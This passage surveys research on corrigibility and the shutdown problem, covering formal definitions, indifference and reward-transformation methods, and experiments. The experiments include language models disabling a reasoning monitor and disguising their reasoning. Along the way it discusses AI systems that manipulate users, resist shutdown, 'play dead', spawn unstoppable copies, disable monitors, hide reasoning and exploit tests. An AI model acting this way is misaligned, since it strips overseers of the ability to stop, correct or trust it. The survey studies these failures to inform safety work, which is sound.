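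Carey and Everitt accept that their definition permits other kinds of manipulation. A system could change a person's mood, their preferences or their instructions about anything other than shutdown, as long as it did enough good to compensate. In their example, an AI system cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would not need to shut it down, because letting it continue is better on balance. A system could also manipulate someone into being vigilant.

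Soares and colleagues' criteria also concern what a system is trying to do, as the word "attempt" indicates. They explain why with an example in which a designer penalises deception, but the agent would still gain by misleading its programmers. The agent then has a reason to look for ways of influencing their beliefs that the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues consider it a mistake to build a system that conducts this search, even if its programmers believe the search will fail, and they want a system with no incentive to search. But an agent that searched constantly and never found anything could still be shutdown instructable, because its behaviour towards people would be the same as if it had never looked.

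Carey and Everitt acknowledge that formalising corrigibility directly would probably require a definition of intent. They defend their behavioural definition as easier to test, because it requires no access to the system's internals and doesn't assume that the system maximises a utility function. This advantage applies to obedience, since a tester can issue a shutdown request and see whether the system complies. However, no number of successful trials proves that it will comply with probability one. Vigilance and caution are harder to test because both formulas contain the human's utility. Nayebi objects that relying on an explicit measure of human utility limits the definition's practical use, and Carey and Everitt describe both conditions as value-laden.

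In their formal requirements, Soares and colleagues add that a system should have no incentive to cause its own shutdown and should otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. Shutdown instructability includes neither requirement, so the chatbot that always shuts down satisfies it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also leaves out the ban on causing shutdown, on the grounds that encouraging people to shut a system down may be desirable if the system would otherwise cause a catastrophe. Vigilance sometimes requires such encouragement. If the human doesn't know that carrying on would be worse than shutdown on average, the system may have to tell them.

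### A looser definition of shutting down

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) uses a weaker condition to study whether a system that shuts down in testing will also shut down in a slightly different setting. It models an agent that moves between states, some of which are designated as safe. The agent cannot leave a safe state, which might be one where it has switched itself off or handed control to humans. A policy is safe if it reaches one of these states with probability one after a finite number of steps.

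One of their theorems concerns policies that score close to the maximum on a known objective. Suppose that, in the test environment, every policy within ε of the best possible score reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average. Then, in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best score reaches one in at most N + 1 steps on average, provided that no unsafe state closely resembles a safe one.

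Gunter and colleagues note that, unlike shutdown instructability, this condition ensures neither obedience nor vigilance. A system can meet the condition even if it resists shutdown for a while, or improperly influences the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later. Researchers can add something like caution by counting a shutdown as safe only if it is harmless. They can also require the agent to shut down within five minutes of deployment, or without having created remote subagents.

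The looser condition has no variable for a human request, so a system can meet it even if its behaviour doesn't depend on what anyone wants or says. A machine that ran for a year and then switched itself off would qualify even if people had been asking it to stop throughout. Gunter and colleagues point out that adding a tiny chance of shutdown to every step makes any system safe by their definition, though they do not regard this as an adequate solution. With a chance of one in a million at each step, the system would run for a million steps on average.

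Their theorem excludes unsafe states that resemble safe ones because an agent might "play dead". They construct an environment in which the agent can enter a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but from which it has a small chance of escaping at each step. A very small change to the original environment can create this state, and in the changed environment no nearly optimal policy ever reaches a safe state. Someone testing for obedience who checked only whether the system had gone quiet would record a successful shutdown, even though the dormant system still has S = 1.

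## Following wants without instructions: shutdown alignment and non-obstruction

A shutdown instructable system needs someone to supervise it, because it may keep doing harm if nobody asks it to stop. Carey and Everitt describe a second way to keep control, in which the system acts on what the human wants without waiting for an instruction. They call a system *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever that would be better for the human, whether or not the human has asked it to.

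### Stopping without a request

The formal condition is

E[U | pa_H] < E[U_{S=0} | pa_H] implies P(S = 0 | pa_H) = 1

for all the information pa_H that the human might have. The inequality is the same as in the definition of vigilance. Vigilance says that the human must then request shutdown, while alignment says that the system must shut down. The request itself does not appear in the formula.

If a system is certain to shut down, its policy has the same result as a forced shutdown, so the inequality cannot hold. The definition therefore simplifies to requiring that, whatever the human knows, the policy does at least as well on average as a forced shutdown. A system that always shuts down satisfies this definition, as it does the definition of instructability.

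The average depends on what the human knows, even if the system knows more. So the earlier chatbot that gives no warning of its occasional harmful conversations counts as shutdown aligned, because an uninformed user still gains on average by continuing.

Manipulate-invert, the policy that manipulates users and then does the opposite of what they ask, is also shutdown aligned. It disobeys every request, but it can infer from each one what the user really wants, and it shuts down for every user who would be better off if it did.

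The main argument for alignment is that it does not require constant supervision. Suppose an assistant runs a long job overnight, and the job starts deleting files that its user needs. With an instructable assistant, the user must either be awake to stop the job or not let it run overnight. An aligned assistant can stop the job itself. Carey and Everitt expect such a system to infer people's preferences from previous interactions or other data. They relate the idea to "fiduciary AI", which would act on an overseer's values without waiting for orders.

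Alignment also guarantees benefit if the system is cautious. An aligned policy does at least as well as a forced shutdown in every situation, and therefore overall, and caution means that a forced shutdown is worth at least zero. Without caution, the guarantee fails, because a chatbot that holds the only copy of its user's records can do harm and still count as aligned.

### From instructability to alignment, and sometimes back

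Every shutdown instructable system is shutdown aligned, because a vigilant human requests shutdown whenever it is needed and an obedient system complies. Not every shutdown aligned system is shutdown instructable, however, since manipulate-invert is aligned but disobedient.

Carey and Everitt give four conditions under which an aligned system must be at least *weakly* instructable, meaning that it obeys the shutdown requests people actually make:

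1. The system does not always shut down.
2. Its decision D₂ determines whether it shuts down.
3. It is uncertain about the human's values. If the human requests shutdown or fails to be vigilant, shutdown might be the better option as far as the system can tell.
4. It is cautious.

Alignment ensures vigilance, because the policy has already dealt with any reason the human might have to request shutdown. Caution is one of the conditions, so only obedience remains to be established.

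The system obeys because it is uncertain whether stopping would be better for the user. Suppose a chatbot does not manipulate its users and sees only their requests. When a user says "stop", there is some chance that the user would be better off stopping. If the chatbot carried on, it would leave some users worse off than shutdown would, so it would not be aligned. This argument does not apply to manipulate-invert, which has no such uncertainty because only users who value the conversation will say "stop" to it.

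However, the uncertainty condition as printed is stricter than this explanation suggests. If the human ever requests shutdown, the formula requires that shutdown might be better whatever the system observes, even when the human has just asked it to continue. An aligned system could then never continue, which contradicts the first condition. Read literally, the theorem therefore covers only systems whose users never request shutdown, and these satisfy weak obedience trivially. The chatbot argument needs only the weaker assumption that each request to stop might come from someone who would be better off stopping.

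Weak instructability is also a modest conclusion, because a system can have it without responding to instructions. For example, a chatbot might leave users alone and decide from an accurate profile whether each of them values the conversation. If these users ask for what they want, the chatbot always does what they ask, so it is weakly instructable. But if a tester changed a request without changing the profile, the chatbot's behaviour would stay the same.

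### Turner's version of non-obstruction

A principal may also want to know what would happen if their preferences changed. Carey and Everitt take this test from the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, who calls the property *non-obstruction* and suggested in 2020 that it explains why people want corrigible systems.

Turner imagines a game that begins with a human deciding whether to switch on an AI system. A goal is a payoff function, which gives a number to each way the game could end, and the human has a plan for each goal they might have. The system is non-obstructive for a set of goals if, for every goal in the set,

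value of the human's plan with the system on ≥ value of the human's plan with the system off.

In his example, a human who leaves the system off can choose between donuts and dogs. If the human switches it on, the system chooses between pancakes, donuts and dogs. A system that always chooses pancakes helps people who like pancakes best, since they can't get pancakes with the system off, but it obstructs people who would rather have donuts or dogs. A system that always chooses dogs obstructs people who prefer donuts. Every fixed choice obstructs someone, but a system could avoid this by leaving the choice to the human. The human's plan depends on their goal, so the outcome can too, even if the system never learns that goal.

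This also gives Turner an indirect account of manipulation. Suppose someone asks an AI system for help choosing shoes and would end up buying blue ones no matter what they had originally wanted. The system has obstructed most of the preferences the person might have had, whether or not anyone can identify which of its remarks were manipulative.

Turner treats corrigibility as a means to non-obstruction and argues that a system can have either without the other. A system that hid from everyone, replaced the little energy it used and never interfered would obstruct nobody, but nobody could correct it. A system might also accept every correction and still obstruct people if it acted too quickly for them to correct it in time.

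Whether a system counts as obstructive depends on what would happen with it off. If another AI system were about to kill everyone, a system that killed everyone first would not count as obstructive. Turner also excludes some goals as silly, such as the goal that nobody ever activates an AI system, because every system obstructs that one.

### Changing what people want and what they do

Carey and Everitt move this test into their shutdown problem. A policy *weakly outperforms shutdown* if

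E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}]

They then consider a list of possible changes to the human. Each change gives the human a new utility function, gᵁ, and a new rule for making requests, gᴴ. Someone who comes to like the chatbot, for example, may also stop asking it to shut down. A policy is non-obstructive for the list if it weakly outperforms shutdown after every change on it. The policy itself stays the same, so the definition tests how the existing policy would perform with a different human.

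The published definition uses "greater than or equal to", and the theorem below would be false with a strict inequality. A system that always shuts down does exactly as well as shutdown, so it would then count as obstructive. Since it is also obedient and ensures vigilance, it would be a counterexample to the theorem.

Turner compares running a system with never switching it on, while Carey and Everitt's formula compares it with shutting the system down after it has acted. Their test is therefore easier to pass for a system that makes itself indispensable. The chatbot with the user's records passes because it does less harm than shutting it down would. It fails Turner's test if the user would have been at zero without ever using it.

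### The equivalence theorem

Michael Dennis, commenting on Turner's proposal, suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to avoid obstructing people. Carey and Everitt partly confirm this for changes that *preserve vigilance*, meaning that the human stays vigilant in every setting of the outside factors where they were vigilant before. This excludes changes after which the human stops paying attention and no longer asks for a shutdown they need. They prove that a policy avoids obstructing people under every vigilance-preserving change exactly when it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

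One direction of the proof starts with a policy that is obedient and ensures vigilance:

1. The human remains vigilant after the change, because the theorem considers only changes that preserve vigilance.
2. The system remains obedient. Obedience concerns what happens when an intervention sets the request to "shut down", and that intervention overrides the human's new rule for making requests. The new utility function makes no difference either, because utility comes after shutdown in the causal order.
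3. A vigilant human and an obedient system together do at least as well as a forced shutdown, by the same argument that showed instructable systems to be beneficial.

The second step of the published proof contains an error. It concludes from obedience that the probability of shutdown after a request is 0, but obedience means that this probability is 1. The version in Carey's thesis has the same error. Replacing 0 with 1 corrects the line without changing the rest of the argument.

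To prove the other direction, Carey and Everitt take a policy that fails one of the two conditions and construct a human whom it obstructs. If the policy doesn't ensure vigilance, the human fails to request shutdown in some situations where they should. The constructed human's utility function adds a large penalty if the system carries on in those situations. If the policy is disobedient, it might ignore a request in some situation. The constructed human makes a request in that situation and suffers a large penalty if the system ignores it. Neither penalty applies when the system shuts down, so a large enough penalty makes the policy worse for this human than shutdown.

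The theorem does not involve caution, so non-obstruction is weaker than instructability and permits the indispensable chatbot. Carey and Everitt also use the theorem to defend their strict requirements. Even a rare lapse in vigilance, or disobedience to a request that nobody currently makes, leaves some possible human worse off because they failed to control the system.

### A user who simply wants obedience

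A shutdown aligned system can be obstructive even if a change to the user's utility function preserves vigilance. Carey and Everitt show this with manipulate-invert and a user who only wants the chatbot to obey, and whose requests follow the same rule as before. Carey and Everitt report an expected utility of −1 for the chatbot and 0 for a forced shutdown.

The paper's short formula for the new utility function does not by itself produce these figures. They follow if obedience is worth 1 and disobedience −1:

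| Original attitude to the conversation | Request after manipulation | Chatbot's action | Utility | Utility under a forced shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values it | Stop | Continues | −1 | 1 |
| Doesn't value it | Continue | Stops | −1 | −1 |
| Average | | | −1 | 0 |

The change preserves vigilance, because shutdown would be better only for users in the first row, and they do ask the chatbot to stop. Respect-obey, which leaves users alone and does as they ask, would score 1.

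Manipulate-invert is aligned with what users originally wanted from the conversation, but it stops being aligned once they want something else. Shutdown alignment concerns one utility function, so it doesn't guarantee alignment with others that a person might come to have.

### How much depends on the range of changes

Few people care only about obedience, but manipulate-invert also fails in a more ordinary case. Suppose users keep their original preferences about the conversation but learn to resist the manipulation, so they now ask for what they want. The chatbot still does the opposite of what they ask, which satisfied them only while the manipulation worked. It now stops for users who value the conversation and continues for those who don't, so its expected utility falls to −1/2.

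A system that infers wants without manipulating anyone is easier to defend. The next table compares respect-obey, manipulate-invert, the profile-reading chatbot, and a combined policy that does not manipulate users and continues only if both the profile and the request favour continuing. It uses the equations from the original chatbot example, with the changes shown. A forced shutdown scores 0 in every row, so a negative score means the policy is obstructive.

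| Change in the users | Respect-obey | Manipulate-invert | Profile only | Profile and request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Their preferences and requests reverse, but the profile stays the same | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| They only want obedience | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| They resist manipulation | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| They never ask the chatbot to stop, and an unwanted conversation costs 3 | −1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

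The profile-reading chatbot fails only when its profile is out of date. Carey and Everitt's definition makes this failure easy to produce, because it changes the human's utility and requests but leaves all other evidence unchanged. In practice, people who change their minds often show it in other ways, such as replying more briefly or leaving earlier. If the profile changed along with the users' preferences, this chatbot would score 1/2 in that row as well. It would then adapt to what people want without instructions, as people do when they respond to what political scientists call anticipated reactions.

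A defender of inferred wants can likewise reply that if a user cares about obedience, a system that understands the user should discover this and obey. But the system has to discover it before it overrides a request, and the request may be the best evidence it gets. Turner similarly argues for corrigibility on the grounds that people's goals are private, so their own plans are more likely to reflect those goals than an AI system's policy is.

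Respect-obey fails only in the last row, where users no longer make the requests they need to. The equivalence theorem excludes this change because it doesn't preserve vigilance. Yet inattentive users are the main reason for wanting a system that can act without instructions. The theorem shows that obedience and vigilance are necessary and sufficient for a range of changes that leaves out the cases where relying on instructions is most likely to fail.

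Carey and Everitt acknowledge that alignment might ensure non-obstruction under some other restriction on the changes. They argue that instructable systems would then be non-obstructive too, because every instructable system is aligned. They conclude that instructable policies are non-obstructive over a strictly larger set of changes than aligned ones. This conclusion compares the guarantees for the two classes, and it need not hold for individual policies. In the last row, for example, the profile-reading chatbot does better than respect-obey, although only respect-obey is fully instructable.

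The theorem also places no limit on how much a person might mind a failure. Suppose a system is worth 1 unit on average, and on one occasion in 1,000 it ignores its user's request to shut down. If each ignored request left the user an extra 2,000 units worse off, the average would fall to −1, and the system would be obstructive. If the extra loss could never exceed 100 units, the average would still be at least 0.9. Near-perfect obedience can therefore be enough to avoid obstruction when the possible loss is limited, even though the theorem requires perfect obedience.

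Widening the range is not always desirable either. Turner would prefer a system that obstructs people who want to torture others. Carey and Everitt accept that designers may have to restrict users' control when some users make harmful requests. Choosing which changes to permit is therefore partly a judgement about whose possible wants deserve protection.

For shutdown, a designer can use both instructions and inferred wants. The combined policy in the table stops if either the request or the profile favours stopping, and it does no worse than shutdown in any row. It is fully instructable, because a request to stop always works, and it can also stop for a user who isn't paying attention. However, an out-of-date profile can make it stop when the user wants to continue, so it scores 0 in the second row, where respect-obey scores 1/2.

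This solution relies on shutdown being a safe option that either source of evidence can trigger. The reporting assistant has no such option. If the principal says "send" but the other evidence suggests they want the report held, either action could be wrong, so the designer has to decide which evidence the assistant should follow.

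## Objectives and tests for systems meant to meet these definitions

A designer who wants a system to stop on request usually has to choose an objective whose best policies make it stop. Carey and Everitt analyse four candidate objectives in their shutdown problem, in which a system makes one decision before the human's request and another after it. Three come from earlier research, and each secures obedience, vigilance and caution only under strong assumptions. The fourth, their own, imposes these three conditions as constraints, but it requires information that a designer is unlikely to have.

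### Utility indifference and causal indifference

An agent that earns reward only while it is running has a reason to prevent a shutdown request. Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, compensates the agent for what it would lose. It uses two reward functions. R_N is the reward for the agent's ordinary task. R_S applies after a shutdown request, and is zero if the agent and all its copies stop, or −k if any of them keeps running. After a shutdown request, the agent receives R_S plus the compensation

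f = E[R_N | H = 1] − E[R_S | H = 0]

where H = 1 lets the agent continue and H = 0 asks it to stop. The compensation cancels the expected value of R_S, so the agent expects E[R_N | H = 1] whichever request it receives. It gains nothing by making either request more likely.

Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, has the agent maximise

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)]

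The agent prepares for two worlds, one where an intervention sets the request to "continue" and one where it sets the request to "stop". The agent's actions cannot make either world more likely. Both methods remove the agent's incentive to control the request, because the agent plans as though its first decision had no effect on the request.

In this example, a chatbot has four options for its first decision, and k is 100. Manipulating users and warning them about possible harm each take a little time away from the conversation. Starting a copy that nobody can stop makes the conversation slightly more rewarding. The last three columns give the chatbot's expected score under each objective. "No compensation" means the chatbot receives R_N after "continue" and R_S after "stop".

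| First decision | Users who ask to stop | R_N if the conversation continues | No compensation | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave users alone | 50% | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Manipulate users | 10% | 9 | 8.1 | 9 | 9 |
| Start an unstoppable copy | 50% | 11 | −44.5 | 11 | −89 |
| Warn users | 60% | 9.9 | 4.0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

Without compensation, the chatbot does best by manipulating users so that fewer of them ask it to stop. Utility indifference removes that advantage, but it also removes the deterrent against creating the copy. If a user asks the chatbot to stop and the copy keeps running, R_S is −100, but the compensation rises to 111, so the chatbot's expected total is still 11. A larger penalty would not help, because the compensation would grow by the same amount. Once the copy exists, the chatbot's second decision cannot cause shutdown, so obedience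 fails.

Carey and Everitt must therefore assume that the agent can still obey no matter what it did first. They also assume that, under any policy, the human might make either request and shutdown does no harm on average, and that an indifferent agent will leave the human vigilant. Even then, they prove only weak instructability, which covers the requests people actually make.

Causal indifference deals with the copy because the penalty counts in full in the world where an intervention sets the request to "stop". Carey and Everitt show that the chosen policy is fully obedient if some obedient policy exists and k is large enough. However, their proof that the policy is instructable assumes that it also ensures vigilance and is cautious.

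The row for warnings shows why that assumption matters. A warning can help users decide when to stop, but the objective fixes their requests in advance, so the chatbot isn't rewarded for the better decision. Giving the warning loses it 0.1, so it scores higher by staying silent. Indifference removes the incentive to inform people about shutdown as well as the incentive to mislead them.

### Learning what the human wants

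Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, gives the system the human's utility as its objective. The system does not know what the human values, so it has to learn this from the human's behaviour, including instructions. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, E[U]. Unlike indifference, this objective gives the system a reason to ask questions and provide information.

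Carey and Everitt show that such a system is shutdown aligned under four conditions:

1. Its observations reveal what the human values.
2. Its decision determines whether it shuts down.
3. The human never requests shutdown when continuing would be better.
4. It knows everything the human observes when making the request.

These conditions are hard to meet, and shutdown alignment doesn't guarantee obedience. In the original chatbot example, respect-obey and manipulate-invert both maximise the objective, but only respect-obey is obedient.

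A system with the wrong starting beliefs may also ignore the request that should have corrected it. Suppose half of a chatbot's users dislike the conversation, but the chatbot starts out believing that only 1% do, and users ask for the wrong thing 5% of the time. When a user says "stop", the chatbot calculates only a 16% chance that the user would be better off stopping, so it carries on. With the correct starting belief, it would calculate a 95% chance. If continuing is worth 1 to users who like the conversation and −1 to the others, and stopping is worth 0, ignoring every request gives an average of 0, while obeying them would give 0.45.

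Better evidence could correct the chatbot's mistaken belief. But a principal may need to stop a system before it has collected that evidence, or because it interprets evidence in a faulty way.

### Making the three conditions into constraints

Carey and Everitt propose maximising the expected value of any reward R, but only over policies that are obedient, ensure vigilance and are cautious. If at least one policy satisfies these constraints, the resulting policy is instructable by definition. Extra reward cannot compensate for a failure to shut down. Replacing these constraints with the condition for shutdown alignment would produce a system that is aligned but not necessarily instructable.

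Vigilance and caution both depend on U, the human's true utility. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who knew U could build a system to maximise it and would have much less need for instructions. Instructability could still help if people later changed their minds. But correction is meant to protect people from mistakes in the system's objective, including mistakes about what they value, and an algorithm that needs the correct utility function from the start cannot provide that protection.

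For example, suppose users who dislike a conversation lose 1 unit by continuing, but the designer models this as a gain of 0.1. Under that model, nobody is ever better off stopping, so every user counts as vigilant whatever they know. The chatbot can therefore persuade all of them to continue without violating the vigilance constraint. It must still stop if anyone asks, because the obedience constraint does not contain U.

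Carey and Everitt suggest approximations that need less knowledge of people's values. AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan, or a system could learn to explain the consequences of its actions. To make a system cautious, a designer could penalise large or irreversible effects. None of these methods by itself ensures vigilance with probability one, so how close an approximation must be for safety in practice remains an open question.

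The obedience constraint also requires the designer to specify what counts as shutdown.

### Rewarding actions as if updates were refused

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) describes how to change the reward for almost any goal so that the agent accepts updates, which can replace its goal or shut it down. Hudson proposes this partly in response to evidence that current models sometimes act to avoid modification or shutdown.

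A goal here consists of a reward function and a discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count. The goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if updates sent through designated channels had no effect on the goal. A robot's goal is not corrigible if the robot makes a detour to disable a shutdown signal but would go straight to its destination if the signal had no effect. A goal that leads the robot out of its way to trigger the signal is not corrigible either. Like the definitions of control, this definition depends on what would happen if something were different, but it requires the agent's best actions to stay the same.

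The transformation has four steps:

1. Give the agent a way to refuse updates at no cost. It then has no reason to use a more expensive method, such as disabling the signal.
2. For each action, estimate the total reward the agent would earn under its original goal if it took that action while refusing updates.
3. Give the agent that amount as its reward for choosing the action, whether or not it actually refuses. Set the discount factor to zero, so that only this immediate reward counts.
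4. Add a bonus, δ, if it accepts updates.

In symbols, let a₀ be an action taken while refusing updates and a₁ the same action taken while accepting them. The new reward is

R_C(a₀) = Q(a₀)

R_C(a₁) = Q(a₀) + δ

where Q is the estimate from the second step. Both versions receive the value of refusing, and acceptance also earns the bonus.

Suppose a robot can reach a target worth 32 in ten steps, but must cross a tile that shuts it down 90% of the time if it accepts the shutdown signal. A detour to a button that disables the tile adds six steps. The original goal discounts reward by 5% per step. In the table, each route is a single action and the bonus is 8.

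| Route and response to shutdown | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, refuse | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Direct, accept | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| Press the button first, refuse | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Press the button first, accept | 14.1 | 22.1 |

Under the original goal, the robot goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If its designer only bans refusal, the robot's best remaining option is to press the button, which complies with the ban but ensures that it never receives a shutdown signal. After the transformation, its best option is to take the direct route and accept the signal.

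*Corrigibility Transformation* proves that this works for every goal that does not include its own preservation as an end in itself. The transformed goal also loses no expected reward before the first update request, as long as the world reacts to the agent's actions in the same way whichever goal the agent has. If updates never changed the agent's goal, no other corrigible goal would do better by the original goal's standards.

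The proof assumes that interfering with updates puts the robot at some disadvantage. If the robot could disable the tile without delay, it would have no reason to leave the tile alone. An extension of the method penalises creating agents that do not accept updates, but the designer must identify the actions that would create them.

Under this method, the agent is only as vigilant and cautious as its original goal makes it. It might prevent a shutdown request as a side effect of something else, or do serious damage before anyone can make one. The transformed reward also scores every action as if the agent were going to refuse updates so, like utility indifference, it gives the agent no reason to prepare for a shutdown, for example by saving work that people will need afterwards.

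### Results in gridworlds and language models

Hudson tested the method with small neural networks that moved around a grid. In one experiment, the agent had to pass a designated shutdown tile and another shutdown tile that was not a legitimate channel. Each tile had a 90% chance of triggering a shutdown and could be disabled by its own button. Hudson trained each type of agent with 64 different random seeds.

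With both tiles active, the transformed agents accepted the designated shutdown in 89% of runs, close to the rate at which the tile sent a signal. Agents with ordinary training accepted it in 6% of runs and refused it in 78%. Agents that could not refuse never accepted a shutdown, and pressed the disabling button in 63% of runs. When the designated tile was off, all the transformed agents reached the target, compared with 98% of the agents with ordinary training.

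The other gridworld experiment tested whether agents would accept a change of goal. An agent earned reward for picking both ripe and unripe fruit, but if it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it was likely to receive an update that replaced its policy with one for picking only ripe fruit. Hudson ran 32 training runs and evaluated each on 1,024 random environments. With a medium amount of fruit, the acceptance rate was 98% for the transformed agents, 88% for agents that received a large reward for updating, and 5% for ordinary agents. The rate was only 48% for agents that could not refuse, because they mostly avoided supervised fruit, picking an average of 0.5 pieces compared with 8 for ordinary agents.

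A third experiment used prompts instead of training. Three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, each attempted 64 programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The prompt told them to do this and warned that their code would not run if a monitor detected the intention in their reasoning. In two versions of the prompt, the models could disable the monitor. Their goal in one was to pass without getting caught, and in the other it was to act as though they would disable the monitor without actually doing so.

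| Average for the three models | Ordinary goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited the tests | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The models differed widely around these averages. Under the ordinary goal, GLM-5-Turbo disabled the monitor every time, Kimi-K2.5 on 87.5% of tasks, and GPT-OSS-120B on 32.8%. Kimi-K2.5 made almost all the attempts to disguise reasoning.

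This is weaker evidence for the transformation than the gridworld results. The transformed goal told the models not to disable the monitor, so much of the change could be ordinary instruction-following. A third prompt that kept the original goal and only added a ban on disabling the monitor would have helped separate the two explanations. The experiment also did not train the models on the transformed reward. Hudson expects such training to produce more robust behaviour.

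### Ranking deference above usefulness

Nayebi puts more of the desired behaviour into the objective. In the one-round game of acting, switching off or waiting for approval, the assistant and the human may each have information that the other lacks, and the assistant can send a message. Its objective combines five utilities:

- **U₁, deference:** 1 for waiting, −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off.
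- **U₂, access to the switch:** zero if the expected chance that the off switch works stays the same, and negative if it changes.
- **U₃, truthfulness:** 1 if everything the assistant tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
- **U₄, low impact:** zero if the assistant preserves the ability to achieve a range of other goals, and as low as −1 if it does not.
- **U₅, usefulness:** the value of the task's outcome, between −B and B.

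The assistant maximises the weighted sum α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, with the weights in decreasing order. The weights must also satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/|c|)α₅

where c is the smallest possible penalty for impact, so |c| is its size. These gaps prevent the lower utilities from jointly outweighing a more important one.

Nayebi's first theorem is that every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves access to the switch unchanged, tells the truth, has minimal impact, and pursues the task within those limits. The proof compares the lowest score an assistant can get when it behaves well with the highest it can get when it doesn't. For example, let B = 1 and |c| = 0.5, and let the weights be 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1. An assistant that waits scores at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, even if it lies, has the greatest possible impact and is useless. One that does not wait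 scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, so waiting is always better. Similar comparisons establish truthfulness and low impact.

The theorem shows that the assistant will wait, but the rules of the game ensure that an "off" reply takes effect. U₂ has a related problem. Its definition counts the switch as working if waiting and then receiving "off" leads to a shutdown state, but any state reached that way is a shutdown state by definition. Taken literally, this definition means that the switch works in every state and U₂ is always zero. Designers would need an independent definition of shutdown for this utility to detect a broken switch.

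Nayebi also considers errors in learning the utilities. In one round, the probability of acting without approval, lying or having excessive impact is at most Cε, where ε is the planning error plus four times the largest error in the learned objective, and C depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, C is 3.2. Even with perfect planning, keeping the bound below 0.1% would require the largest error in the learned objective to be less than about 0.00008, on a scale that runs from −30 to 17.

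The result for repeated rounds is more restrictive because it requires the gaps to be large enough that no later reward can compensate for a failure now. Nayebi says that for discount factors of 1/2 or more, designers have to limit later rewards as well as adjust the weights. The gridworld agents' original goal had a discount factor of 0.95, so this restriction would affect even fairly ordinary tasks.

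### Why corrigibility and benefit can come apart

In Nayebi's counterexample, a corrigible assistant harms the human it serves. The proposed action is worth −2 and shutdown is worth −1. The assistant waits and tells the truth, as the theorem requires, but the human always approves the action, so the result is −2.

This doesn't contradict Carey and Everitt's proof that instructable systems are beneficial, because the counterexample violates two of its assumptions. The human is not vigilant, since shutdown would be better than the action. The situation also fails the caution condition, since shutdown is harmful. Changing these features one at a time shows that the proof needs both:

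| Human's response | Value of the action | Value of shutdown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always approves | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Requests shutdown when it is better | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Always approves | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Requests shutdown when it is better | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The last case is the only one that satisfies vigilance and caution, and the only one with a non-negative result. The assistant behaves the same way in all four cases, so its behaviour alone cannot guarantee a benefit.

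### Changing only the instruction

A tester can check whether a system's behaviour depends on instructions by changing only the instruction, whatever objective the designer used. For example, the reporting assistant would get the same report, background information and tools twice, once with the instruction "send" and once with "hold".

Testing a system that chooses partly at random requires repeated trials. Suppose the assistant holds the report in 90 of 100 trials when the instruction is "hold" and in 10 of 100 when it is "send". The estimated effect of the instruction is 80 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. For the contrary assistant, the effect would be large and negative.

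A tester can also change what the assistant reads about the principal's preferences while keeping the instruction the same. This tests whether the assistant's behaviour depends on stated preferences. It cannot show how the assistant would respond if the principal changed their mind without saying so, because nothing the assistant observes would change.

Testing the two together shows which one the assistant follows when they conflict. The table gives the expected action for five simple policies.

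| Policy | Says "send", prefers it sent | Says "hold", prefers it sent | Says "send", prefers it held | Says "hold", prefers it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always send | Send | Send | Send | Send |
| Follow the instruction | Send | Hold | Send | Hold |
| Follow the stated preference | Send | Send | Hold | Hold |
| Hold if either favours holding | Send | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| Do the opposite of the instruction | Hold | Send | Hold | Send |

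The second, third and fourth policies behave identically when the instruction and the preference agree, so distinguishing them requires tests where the two conflict. Testing only one kind of conflict can also mislead. For the policy that holds the report if either the instruction or the preference favours holding, changing the instruction has no effect when the principal prefers the report held, but it changes the outcome when the principal prefers the report sent.

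Hudson's comparison of prompts has a similar design, because the ordinary and transformed versions differ only in their statement of the goal. The models' decisions about the monitor depended heavily on that statement. Smaller changes to the wording would be needed to establish which part of it mattered.

To test shutdown, the tester should check for remaining processes and delegated work, and keep checking long enough to detect a restart, rather than rely on a reply such as "I have stopped".

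### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system obeys a shutdown request in all 3,000 independent trials. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be

(1 − p)^3000

For p = 0.1%, that is about 5%. The trials therefore rule out failure rates above about 0.1% at 95% confidence, but not a rate just below that, at which about 1,000 of every million requests would fail. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require about three million trials without a failure.

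A smaller test with no failures is consistent with a much higher true failure rate. GLM-5-Turbo never disabled the monitor in its 64 tasks with the transformed goal, but even if those tasks were a random sample of similar ones, the true rate of disabling it could be as high as 4.6%.

These calculations require the trials to be independent. Suppose 3,000 trials consist of 30 situations repeated 100 times each, and whether the system obeys depends entirely on the situation. The repetitions then add no information, and the limit on the failure rate is 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

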